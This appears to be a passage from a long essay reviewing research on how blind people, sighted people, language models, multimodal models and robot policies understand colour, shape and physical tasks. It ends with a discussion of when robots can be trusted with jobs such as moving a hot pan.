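If four people said "white" and one said "pale", for example, the score would be (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. The other numbers in the table are correlations between the ways people sorted the animals.

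| Animals sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

When sorting animals by colour, sighted participants put polar bears with sheep and swans, and flamingos with pigs. The blind participants' piles showed no such groups. More than 30% of the blind participants gave answers on the other features that the researchers could not distinguish from those of sighted people, but none did so on colour.

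Blind people did worst on colour when tested on how animals look, even though colour is the easiest feature to describe. They should have done best on it if they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers without hearing a robin described.

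The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Most land mammals have fur, and 30% of the blind participants said that elephants do too, while half said that hippos do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. For sharks, inference worked better than looking. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

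People can infer very little about an animal's colour from its kind, which would explain why blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour. Locke's writings suggest another explanation, which Kim and colleagues accept they cannot fully rule out. A blind person who hears that something is round can connect the word with round things they have felt, but they have no memory to connect with "white". Some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with sight, since the blind participants rated animals as less familiar and differed from the sighted even when sorting animals by diet.

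### Bananas, stop signs and imaginary gems

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested reasoning about colour more directly in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. They asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people to name a common colour for each of 54 objects (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted participants.

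The participants then judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought this likely for two strawberries and for two stop signs, whose colour serves a purpose, but less likely for two books. The researchers also asked how likely two people were to use an object in the same way, and the pattern reversed, with higher ratings for artefacts such as cars than for natural things such as leaves. So the participants were not just rating some kinds of object as more uniform in every respect.

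To rule out memory, the researchers invented an island with an unknown civilisation. Its objects included a green gem called an Enly, which the islanders used for power, and a yellow device called a Kanpa, which sprayed odourless chemicals in the home. Participants judged how likely the next object of the same kind was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, although none of them could have heard anything about these objects. With real objects, blind people had thought it somewhat less likely than sighted people that two natural things of the same kind would share a colour, but the two groups did not differ in this way on the invented objects.

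The explanations were similar too. About a third of each group said that a natural object "just is that way", and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. The groups differed more on artefacts whose colour has no function, with 64% of one group and 44% of the other explaining the colour as a matter of taste.

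Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, sees this as the reverse of what Locke's view implies, which is that blind people should pick up facts such as the colour of tomatoes but miss any deeper understanding. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), she argues that conversation conveys understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts. Operational understanding requires inferring, predicting and explaining, and the blind participants did all three with objects that were new to them.

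The island questions, however, are about why things have the colours they have, and someone could answer many of them without knowing how any two colours are related. If stop signs had a standard smell so that drivers could recognise them, we would expect any two to smell the same, whatever the smell was. A person who reasons well about Enlys may therefore know what colour is for without knowing that orange lies between red and yellow. The results also don't contradict Locke's claim about experience, since they don't suggest that a blind person knows what yellow looks like.

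### Which colours are alike

Many blind people know how colours are related. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they can tell that red is closer to orange than to green and know that colours form a circle. But studies disagree about how closely their knowledge matches that of sighted people. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (Mamus, Speed and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Armin Saysani and colleagues as finding no difference between the groups, and a 1992 study by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper as finding one.

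*Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) describes research in which sighted people categorised colours fairly consistently, while blind people varied much more, apparently depending on their experience with colour words. We should expect this if blind people learn about colour through language, because sighted people can all look at the same tomato, whereas what a blind person learns about its colour depends on what other people happen to mention.

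Blind people also pick up associations that nobody would think to teach them. They associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do, and Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* that the contexts in which colour words occur predict both groups' ratings. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Language therefore seems to supply much of this association, and sight may strengthen it.

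People can know the colour of something without using that knowledge, which was also a problem with language models. In a 2007 study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables. But according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, they did not use colour when they sorted these foods into groups. Their knowledge was not necessarily shallow. A blind shopper cannot pick out a ripe tomato by its colour, so there is little reason for colour to affect which foods seem alike to her.

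*Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes evidence from brain scans that blind and sighted people share a representation of colour derived from language, and that sighted people have a second one derived from their senses. This fits the view that understanding without experience is real but incomplete, although brain scans cannot show whether the sensory representation counts as understanding.

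Deaf people's knowledge of sound is a parallel case. Campbell and colleagues describe a study in which deaf people who had used American Sign Language from birth felt sounds as vibrations. The participants described 95% of the sounds, for example by naming a likely source or signing that the sound was loud. However, the vibrations gave them some access to the sounds through touch, and nothing similar is available for colour.

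### What gestures reveal

Verbal questions may miss knowledge that is hard to put into words. Mamus and colleagues therefore asked 30 Turkish speakers who were blind from birth or early life, and 30 sighted ones, to convey words such as "spoon", "bridge" and "lion" using only gestures. They had six seconds for each word. Afterwards, they had a minute per word to write down at least five typical features of the thing it named.

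The blind participants produced gestures for fewer animals and fewer rarely handled objects, such as bridges, than the sighted participants did. The two groups did not differ significantly on objects that people do handle. Their gestures also differed in style. For "spoon", sighted people pretended to eat, while blind people used their hands to show the spoon's hollow shape, which they knew from touch.

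In the written task, blind and sighted people listed similar numbers of perceptual features overall, though blind people listed fewer for animals. Blind people also mentioned colour and other visual properties less often and animal sounds more often. Sighted people wrote about yellow lions and red cockscombs, whereas blind people said only that something was colourful.

In one study, blind people mentioned the shapes of large objects more often than sighted people did, but traced the outlines of those objects in the air much less often. Words may have given them categories, such as long or round, but not exact contours. However, they also traced fewer outlines of spoons and other things they could handle, so part of the difference may come from how blind people gesture rather than what they know.

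### A very pink party

Metaphors can test whether people can use colour words when knowing the colours of objects doesn't help. In *Statistical or embodied* (2025), Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues compared adults with typical colour vision, colour-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), more than 500 men with typical vision and over 150 colour-blind men chose from a dozen colours the ones that best and least matched a word. The words included emotions, numbers, academic subjects and inventions such as "gricker". The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT they tested, each question more than 100 times.

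For most words, 20% to 40% of the people in each group chose the same colour, where chance would give about 8%. People most often gave blue for "math" and grey for "gricker". GPT-3.5 linked "math" with blue even more strongly, but overwhelmingly gave green for "gricker". For the opposite of "math", people most often chose pink and the model chose purple. The choices of colour-blind and colour-seeing people were much closer to each other than to the model's.

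The researchers also asked participants to interpret metaphors and explain their reasoning. McNulty (2025) reports in *Can ChatGPT actually "see" red?* that painters did markedly better than the others on unfamiliar metaphors, such as "it was a very pink party". ChatGPT explained that metaphor sensibly, mentioning happiness, love and kindness. It failed more often on "the meeting made him burgundy" and when the researchers asked it for the opposite of a colour such as green.

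Guilbeault argues in AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) that if colour-blind people relied only on word statistics, their answers should have resembled GPT-3.5's more than those of people with typical vision. He suggests that they also draw on their emotions, their hearing and the colours or shades they can see. That seems plausible, but the result is weak evidence that seeing colour explains the gap between people and GPT-3.5. Colour-blind people made much the same choices as people with typical vision, so the gap probably has some other cause. Painters may also differ from other people in how much they talk and read about colour.

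The comparison with ChatGPT has further weaknesses. Asking one model a question 100 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than surveying 100 people. "Gricker" also has no correct colour, so the model's answer of green was unusual rather than wrong. The model's trouble with opposites and new metaphors is better evidence of a gap, but the model tested was GPT-3.5, which is very old by the standards of late 2026.

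People born blind provide a stricter test than colour-blind people, most of whom see some colours. *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* found no difference between blind and sighted people in understanding familiar visual metaphors. But people can learn what a familiar metaphor means the same way they learn what a word means, as noted in the paper's discussion.

### Molyneux's question

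In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would, after gaining sight, be able to say which was which just by looking.

Richard Held and colleagues published an experimental answer in 2011, based on five patients aged 8 to 17 who had had little or no sight before treatment. According to *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*, the patients could tell objects apart by sight but could not at first relate what they saw to objects they knew by touch. They developed that ability within days.

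So the answer to Molyneux's question seems to be no, at least when patients first gain sight. A cube has corners whether we see it or feel it, but they could not use this correspondence straight away. Their knowledge of shape did not include the ability to recognise shapes by sight, much as Lewis thought lessons about a taste could not give someone the ability to recognise it.

It is less clear why they improved so quickly. They may have learned to connect what they saw with what they already knew from touch. Or their new sight may at first have been too unpractised to show them the shape of a solid object, even though they could see that two objects were different. To find out how much their knowledge from touch helped, researchers would need to compare them with people who gained sight without that knowledge, but hardly anyone reaches the age of eight without having handled objects.

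Colour raises a different problem, because no one can feel it by touch. A newly sighted person who knew that red is close to orange and far from green would still have to work out which of the colours in front of her was red, as Marianna did with her slides. The results for shape suggest that she might not manage this at first glance, even with all the information she needed.

### How blind people differ from language models

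In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book, whose colours are meant to entertain children, and an instruction manual, which does not need many colours.

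Blind people, sighted people and the model all gave higher numbers when having many colours served a purpose. The table's first results column shows how well individuals' answers correlated with the comparison group's average or with the model's answers. The second shows whether the groups agreed on the size of the difference within each pair.

| Compared | All objects | Differences within pairs |
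|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The last correlation was not statistically significant. GPT-4 agreed with blind people about the pairs but not detectably with sighted people, perhaps because GPT-4 and blind people had both learned from language. With only 30 pairs, the gap between 0.60 and 0.23 could be partly due to chance. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Kawakita and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a model trained on images too, so GPT-4 may not be a pure test of learning from words.

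The explanations differed more. One blind participant reasoned that an instruction manual would need a single colour so people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4 justified its answer with the phrase "most I've seen", which makes sense from a sighted writer but not from a model that has only read about manuals.

Models also differ from blind people in what they get right. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 correctly calls aardvarks brown and axolotls pink, while half of the blind participants in the earlier research did not call bananas yellow. A model can store far more facts than a person, so it has less need to infer them, and its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of reasoning. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 infers how colourful an object is from its purpose, as people seem to.

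*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) points out that blind people have other senses. Someone who has felt a fire and heard a siren can connect "warm colour" and "loud shirt" to those experiences, even if only by analogy. In Harnad's terms, blind people have grounded words to build on. The evidence from blindness therefore shows that people can reason well about colour without sight, but not that they could do so without any senses.

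Blind people also learn through live conversation, in which they can ask what someone means and find out when they have misunderstood. They do not seem to need special teaching. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) cites research suggesting that the language blind children hear does not differ systematically from what sighted children hear. But blindness does affect early vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues compared 36 blind toddlers with 72 sighted toddlers with equally large vocabularies, and found that the blind toddlers said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see".

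Models learn from far more language than people do. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for 50 years would hear about 550 million words, while a model's training text often runs to trillions. Blind adults learn to reason about colour from a tiny fraction of that amount. Either ordinary language contains so much information about colour that a small sample is enough, or people need less language because they already know a lot about the world from their other senses.

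## Whether cameras and robot bodies supply what text lacks

If missing senses were a text-only model's whole problem, a camera should solve much of it, and a robot body should help further. Developers have added both to many language models, so researchers can now check how much difference they make.

### From light to tokens

A camera records the light from a tomato as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) describe the most common way of getting these numbers into a language model in *A failure of Imagination*. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A translation network converts these lists into embeddings of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model receives the picture's embeddings alongside those of a question and processes them all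 in the same way. Developers usually train the combined system on questions about pictures.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes models with other designs, such as Chameleon, which converts a picture into codes from the same fixed vocabulary as its text tokens.

A robot policy also outputs movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that the early policy RT-2 wrote its movements as tokens, much as a language model writes words. OpenVLA-OFT outputs the numbers for each movement directly, and π0.5 generates them with a separate network called an action expert. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

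A model with a camera has contact with the world through the sensor. When a tomato ripens, the pixel values change and so do the picture's embeddings, whereas the word "tomato" starts with the same embedding whatever colour the tomato is. Everything after the sensor is calculation with numbers, as it is for text. A robot has a second point of contact, because its movements change what the camera records next. However, policies like these learn largely by imitating recorded demonstrations, in which someone else's movements determine what the camera records. During that training, the policy is in much the same position as the kitten in the gondola.

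### What pictures add to knowledge in words

Xu, Peng and colleagues found signs that training on images helps models rate visual words, but the models they compared also differed in other ways. A cleaner comparison pairs a text-only model with a multimodal model built directly on it. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang and colleagues tested 30 models, including six such pairs.

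The first test used 349 sets of three sensory adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passed an item if its embedding for the first word was closer to the synonym than to the opposite, so guessing would give about 50%. Most models scored between 50% and 70%, and the multimodal ones did no better overall than their text-only counterparts. The best score, 72.21%, came from BERT, a text-only model from 2018. VisualBERT, which adds images to BERT, scored 64.18%.

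Scores on the test partly reflect factors other than knowledge of the senses. Opposites appear in similar sentences and are often spelled alike, and models tended to put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", and "green" closer to "red" than to "verdant". BERT's lead may be partly because it uses the words on both sides of an adjective, while most of the newer models use only the words before it. Images did help one model, CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions. It scored 75.37% on the visual words, the highest of any model and about five points above BERT.

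The second test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, all in words. One asked whether burgundy, compared with red, is more orange, purple, blue or green, and another whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. People got 86% right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69%. The table gives the scores for the four pairs that took this test.

| Text-only model | Score | Multimodal partner | Score |
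|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.89% |

The multimodal model did better in every pair, but by only 2.32 percentage points on average. The gain was about 2.7 points on visual questions and 1.4 on the others, so pictures may have helped slightly where we would expect them to.

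The models had most trouble with shapes and positions, and less with colour. For example, when asked which way the lower half of a "3" opens if you cut the numeral in half horizontally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "up" instead of "left". Yang and colleagues suggest that captioned still pictures teach models little about what happens when things move or turn. But further training on text-only questions from the same test raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 58% to 79%, which means that much of its shortfall did not come from a missing sense.

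The strongest of these models date from 2024, but some results from 2026 are similar. Singh and colleagues gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and asked how many of each shape the program would draw. Multimodal Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral models did far better when given the finished picture than when given only the program. With only the program, they did no better than their text-only counterparts.

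The researchers then made a copy of a multimodal Qwen model and trained it to produce, from the program alone, the internal states that the original produced from the picture. They did not mention counting during this training, but the copy became better at counting shapes from programs. The improvement extended to scenes with up to eight shapes, although the copy had trained on scenes with at most four. So the original model had useful visual information, but its usual training had not taught it to apply that information to text.

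### Evidence that images change how models reason about text

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect by looking inside ten multimodal models. They averaged a model's internal states for text and for images, and took v, the direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. While the model worked on problems stated only in words, they removed that direction from its state h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

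Removing a particular direction from Chameleon-7B's internal representations lowered its accuracy on a navigation task by about 27 points but did not harm its performance on logical expressions. Removing random directions had no comparable effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered navigation accuracy by only 2 points. Chameleon therefore seems to have learned from training on images a way of reasoning about space that it also uses when there is no image.

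Qwen's text-only version, by contrast, already relied on a similar direction for spatial problems, and training on images strengthened that reliance. This may help explain why Singh and colleagues found no benefit for the Qwen pair. A model could also start using visual states without getting more answers right. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues does not rule this out, because it measured the effect of removing those states, not whether the model does better than it would have without images.

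There is also some evidence that visual training improves performance. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on visual data made models better at retrieving information from text. Models trained only on text tended to use position to track which items belonged together, and visual training made them rely on it less. This improvement doesn't involve knowledge of how things look. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that training on images and video had little effect on language performance, while training on text improved image generation. Initial training on both text and visual data also made models better at answering questions about pictures after further training.

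### When a picture and a sentence disagree

A multimodal model can receive a picture and still take its answer from the text. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which the language part outweighs the vision encoder, sometimes so completely that the picture makes no difference to the answer. Audio models have the same problem. Xie and Alanwar describe a test in which the voice and the words conflict, such as a young adult's voice saying "I am an elderly adult". Twelve audio models gave the answer that matched the voice only 6–31% of the time, and on average they gave the answer that matched the words 64% of the time.

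To measure how much models rely on images and on text, Xie and Alanwar borrowed the cue-conflict method from research on human perception. When sight and touch disagree slightly about an object, people's judgements fall between the two, closer to whichever sense is more reliable at that moment. The researchers gave six vision-language models a picture of a marker on a ruler from 0 to 1 and a sentence about where the marker was. They used six levels of blur for the picture and six levels of vagueness for the sentence.

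Suppose the picture puts the marker at 0.50, the sentence gives a range centred on 0.60, and the model answers 0.58. The answer has moved a fifth of the way from the sentence to the picture, so the picture's weight is 0.2. An ideal observer would set the weight from the errors made with each source alone. If the typical error is σᵥ with only the picture and σₜ with only the sentence, the simplest version of the rule is

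picture's weight = σₜ² / (σᵥ² + σₜ²)

With errors of 0.04 and 0.02, this also gives 0.2. The researchers compared actual and ideal weights over all 36 combinations of blur and vagueness. A slope of 1 means a model's weights change as much as they should, and a slope of 0 means they don't change with reliability.

| Model | Slope, stated range as a firm limit | Slope, simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
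| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The first column is the fairer comparison, because "between 0.5 and 0.7" rules out 0.4. By that standard, the models reached 11–82% of the ideal slope. All six gave the picture more weight when it was relatively more reliable. But 39–78% of their answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range, so a model with an average weight of 0.3 may be copying the sentence in most answers and reading the picture in the rest. People who combine sight and touch seem to differ, because their individual judgements blend the two.

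In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making a banana purple, for instance, and asked models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". The models named the colour in the picture for 64–79% of the clear photographs. Using the object's name lowered the probability of that answer by only 0.04 to 0.09. In five of the six models, the name had relatively more influence when the researchers drained colour from the photograph. These models therefore use colour information from the camera, even when nearly all the text they were trained on describes bananas as yellow.

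All six models are small by late-2026 standards, and four are built on Qwen language models, so the slopes may not apply to the leading systems.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Robot policies tend to have the opposite problem, relying on the camera and ignoring the words. Xie and Alanwar tested two policies in LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks are possible in the same scene, so only the instruction determines which one the policy should do. In LIBERO-Object, each target object always appears with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout identifies the task. The researchers kept the scene the same but replaced its usual instruction with one for another task the robot could do there.

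| Result after the swap | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal: did the instructed task | 97% | 97% |
| LIBERO-Object: did the instructed task | 0% | 28% |
| LIBERO-Object: did the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |
| LIBERO-Object: did neither | 0–3% | 42% |

OpenVLA-OFT also completed the usual task in LIBERO-Object 97–100% of the time when the instruction was gibberish, while π0.5's success rate fell to 62–72%. To check whether separate training on each set of tasks caused this, the researchers tested a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all the sets. It followed the swapped instruction 98% of the time in LIBERO-Goal and 0% in LIBERO-Object.

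The likely explanation is that training rewards a policy only for predicting the demonstrated movements. Let S be the scene, L the instruction and A the correct action. The information that the instruction adds is

I(A; L | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, L)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the action. In LIBERO-Object, the scene already determines the task, so the instruction removes almost no further uncertainty and a policy can ignore it without making more errors. The two policies' different results suggest that the training method also matters. One dropped the redundant instruction completely, and the other kept it with enough influence to disrupt the usual task but not enough to complete the new one reliably.

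Xie and Alanwar then tried to make a policy rely on colour. They painted a small square in the corner of every training picture from LIBERO-Goal, in one of ten colours that identified the task. The policy could have learned to use the square instead of the instruction, but it did not. When the two disagreed, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, about as often as a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that the square indicated only 7–8% of the time. The underlying model could already use instructions, so the square added nothing useful.

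This single experiment tested one policy after a fairly short training run, and longer training might have changed the result. But Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar neglect of instructions in *When Vision Overrides Language*, where they gave three policies new instructions in familiar scenes. The policies touched the named object in 5–31% of trials on average, and the object from the scene's original task in 63–84%. In one set of tasks, removing the original object raised their success rate from 20% to 40%, so inability to carry out the new task was not the only cause of failure.

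Fang and colleagues also found a partial remedy that does not retrain the policy. They predict one action with the instruction, a₁, and one without it, a₀, and then exaggerate the difference:

action = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀), with ω greater than 1

With a separate vision-only model supplying a₀, π0.5 touched the named object in 46% of trials instead of 31%. The method also helped on real robots. The method could not work if the instruction had no effect on the predicted action, so at least some of the failure occurs because the words have too little influence.

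Grant and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining internal states. In each of five robot policies, a probe identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, even though changing the instruction often had little effect on what the robot did. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 97% of 30 trials. Like some text-only models, these policies contain information that they do not use.

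The researchers also tested whether a policy's plan specifies an object or a place. They recorded the state of π0.5's action expert while a real robot arm picked up an object. They then moved the object 10–15 cm and put the recorded state back into the policy. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, even if there was nothing there. Without the recorded state, it went to the new position. The recorded state evidently specified a place rather than an object, and the policy needed fresh camera input to correct it.

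### What video and action can teach

Despite these failures, sensors can add a lot to what a machine can do. The clearest gains come from systems that learn mostly from video or movement. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot video. Without further training, it could pick up and place objects in two laboratories, succeeding 65–80% of the time depending on the object. mimic-video, another system that Xie and Alanwar describe, replaces a policy's vision-language model with one that generates video, and needs about a tenth as much training data. A text-only model could describe how to lift a cup, but to lift one it would need a system that turns camera input into movements.

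Newer policies also generalise better. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that the company's successor to π0.5, announced in April, follows new commands and recombines skills to do tasks that were not in its training data. The policy even enabled a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry-folding data for that robot. In November, Google DeepMind introduced another policy, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable so far. The failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are therefore a poor guide to how often the best current policies fail, although training data in which the scene alone reveals the task could still produce the same problem.

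Sensory data can also connect words to things without enormous amounts of text. Xie and Alanwar mention a model trained on 61 hours of video and sound from one child's head-mounted camera. It learned which words went with which objects and could apply the words to new examples. This is close to what Harnad wanted, because the model learned the words together with the sights they name.

### Perception or more symbols?

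Searle would still say that all these systems only handle symbols, since the camera's signals become numbers before the language model receives them. But the eye also converts light into nerve signals, so the conversion alone cannot be the problem. The signals also aren't arbitrary, unlike the marks given to the man in Searle's robot. In the usual vision encoder, a slightly redder patch can produce slightly different numbers and so change the model's answer about a banana's colour.

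Harnad's view fits the results better, but it needs adjusting because a camera allows words to depend on a detector without ensuring that they do. In LIBERO-Goal, the robot reliably goes to whichever object the instruction names. In LIBERO-Object, the same kind of instruction can fail to affect OpenVLA-OFT, although the object is in full view. Whether a word is grounded in what a machine senses may therefore depend on the situation.

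For those who think understanding lies in structure and use, the coloured squares are a clear case of a correspondence that a system does not use. The square matched the task perfectly, but the policy's success did not depend on it, so on Williams's account the match gave the policy's states no content about the task. The recoloured bananas are better evidence of content about colour. A text-only model's answer might reflect only what people write about bananas, but word statistics cannot explain why a model calls this particular banana purple. It seems reasonable to call that perception in a modest sense, in which a state varies with the light, affects the answer and can be wrong.

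Chalmers and others who take a middle position can accept all of this and still doubt that the machine experiences purple, since a simple rule about pixel values can also recognise a colour.

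## When such systems can be trusted with physical tasks

Someone who leaves a robot to clear up the kitchen relies on it, whether or not it experiences the colours it detects. They trust it, in the sense of relying on it with justification, if they have good evidence that it will do the job, or at least fail harmlessly, in the conditions it is likely to meet. A smooth demonstration can make people confident without providing much evidence. Trust also depends on the task, so the same robot may deserve it for wiping tables but not for carrying knives.

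Most of the evidence comes from tests, and tests cover few of the situations a robot will meet. A real kitchen may have an untested pan on an unfamiliar hob, and a cat on the worktop. Understanding matters because it would justify expecting the robot to succeed there too. If a robot passed its tests by working out how heat, pans and hands affect one another, the same reasoning should help it in many new kitchens, but we have little reason to expect a robot that passed by repeating movements that usually work to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

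Operational understanding is the kind that can justify this expectation. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot needs to anticipate how a change in one thing would affect another, which is the ability Grimm described with his spilled coffee. It also has to use this ability when it acts, because one of the taxi models did almost perfectly on ordinary routes and still got lost after a detour. Experiential grasp contributes much less, since a robot that knew what a burn felt like could still fail to notice that the hob was on.

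### Taking a pan off the stove

A robot asked to take a pan off the stove and put it somewhere safe needs several things from different sources, and it would fail in a different way without each one.

| What the robot needs | Example | Where it can come from | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Lit hobs heat pans, and pans stay hot for a while | Text | It puts the hot pan on a plastic tray |
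| Present facts | This hob is on | Sensors, or a person who has just looked | It explains the danger of hot pans correctly and hands over a hot one |
| Motor control | How hard to grip the handle and how fast to lift | Practice, or a controller that someone else has trained | It chooses the right pan and spills the soup |
| Experience | What a burn feels like | Perhaps only having felt one | Probably nothing, in this task |

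Text about hot pans is plentiful, and the leading models use what they have learned from it. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that controlled a simulated robot arm on tasks very close to this one. A person first asked the robot to move a heated pan onto a wooden board, then said, "Put the pan in my hands." Other versions used a saucepan, a kettle, a ladle or a griddle. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon took the heat into account every time.

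A robot cannot learn from any amount of text whether a particular hob is on. A camera may not be enough to tell whether a pan is hot either, because one that came off the heat a minute ago can look like a cold one. The robot needs a temperature sensor or a memory of seeing the pan on the lit hob.

A model can also have all the relevant information about a scene and still be unable to move a pan. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models had to choose each gripper movement themselves and completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks.

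Experience is the hardest of the four to connect with a failure. A person who has burned herself is careful with pans, but a robot with a thermometer and a rule about safe temperatures can handle them just as carefully. The rule might fail for a handle that is too cool to injure anyone but hot enough to make someone drop the pan. Even then, the designers could add a lower limit, because people can report the temperature at which they let go.

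### When human experience is the standard

Success in some tasks depends on how something looks, feels or tastes to a person. Someone may ask a robot to turn a lamp so that it doesn't dazzle her, or to add salt until the soup tastes right.

Engineers can measure brightness or salt content, ask many people to rate the results, and work out which levels most people find acceptable. A robot that follows such a scale could deserve trust when serving an average person under ordinary conditions, even if it has never tasted anything. Text alone is a weaker guide, at least for taste. The models that Marjieh and colleagues tested matched people's ratings much less closely for taste than for pitch.

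Glare also depends on how light reflects from surfaces, which models have trouble reasoning about. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten leading vision-language models on nine kinds of reasoning, using questions with exact answers, and each model did worst on either optics or topology. The optics questions are about light itself, so wrong answers indicate a gap in operational understanding that giving the models experiences would not obviously fill.

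Someone who has the relevant experience can still be a poor judge for other people. Like most people with complete achromatopsia, Nordby found ordinary daylight dazzling, so his own eyes would have been a poor guide to whether a lamp would bother his colleagues. He would have had to reason about their eyes, as blind adults reason about colours. The simplest solution for a robot adjusting a lamp or salting food is to make a small change and ask the person whether it is right.

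### Planning, perception and control in recent trials

Observers can rarely tell from a failure alone whether a robot chose the wrong action, misjudged the scene or moved badly. Some trials separate these errors by simplifying one part of the task.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a map. The models used simple commands such as "drive" and "rotate", which removed most of the motor control from the test. The six tasks included finding a package, working out which bag held the butter, noticing that the recipient had moved and making the whole butter delivery. Each model attempted each task five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, while three people who did not know the building averaged 95% when they operated the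 robot with the same tools.

The planning errors were basic. In one task, the robot could travel at most 4 metres per command, so the model had to divide a long route into stages. Models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the target and ignored the walls. No model noticed that the recipient had moved. Other failures came from perception or control. Models often could not tell stairs from ramps, and when one approached stairs to photograph them as a warning, it drove the robot off the edge. A model can also know that stairs are unsuitable for wheeled robots without knowing that it is controlling one. Models tried to take the robot down stairs on purpose until the researchers told them it had wheels.

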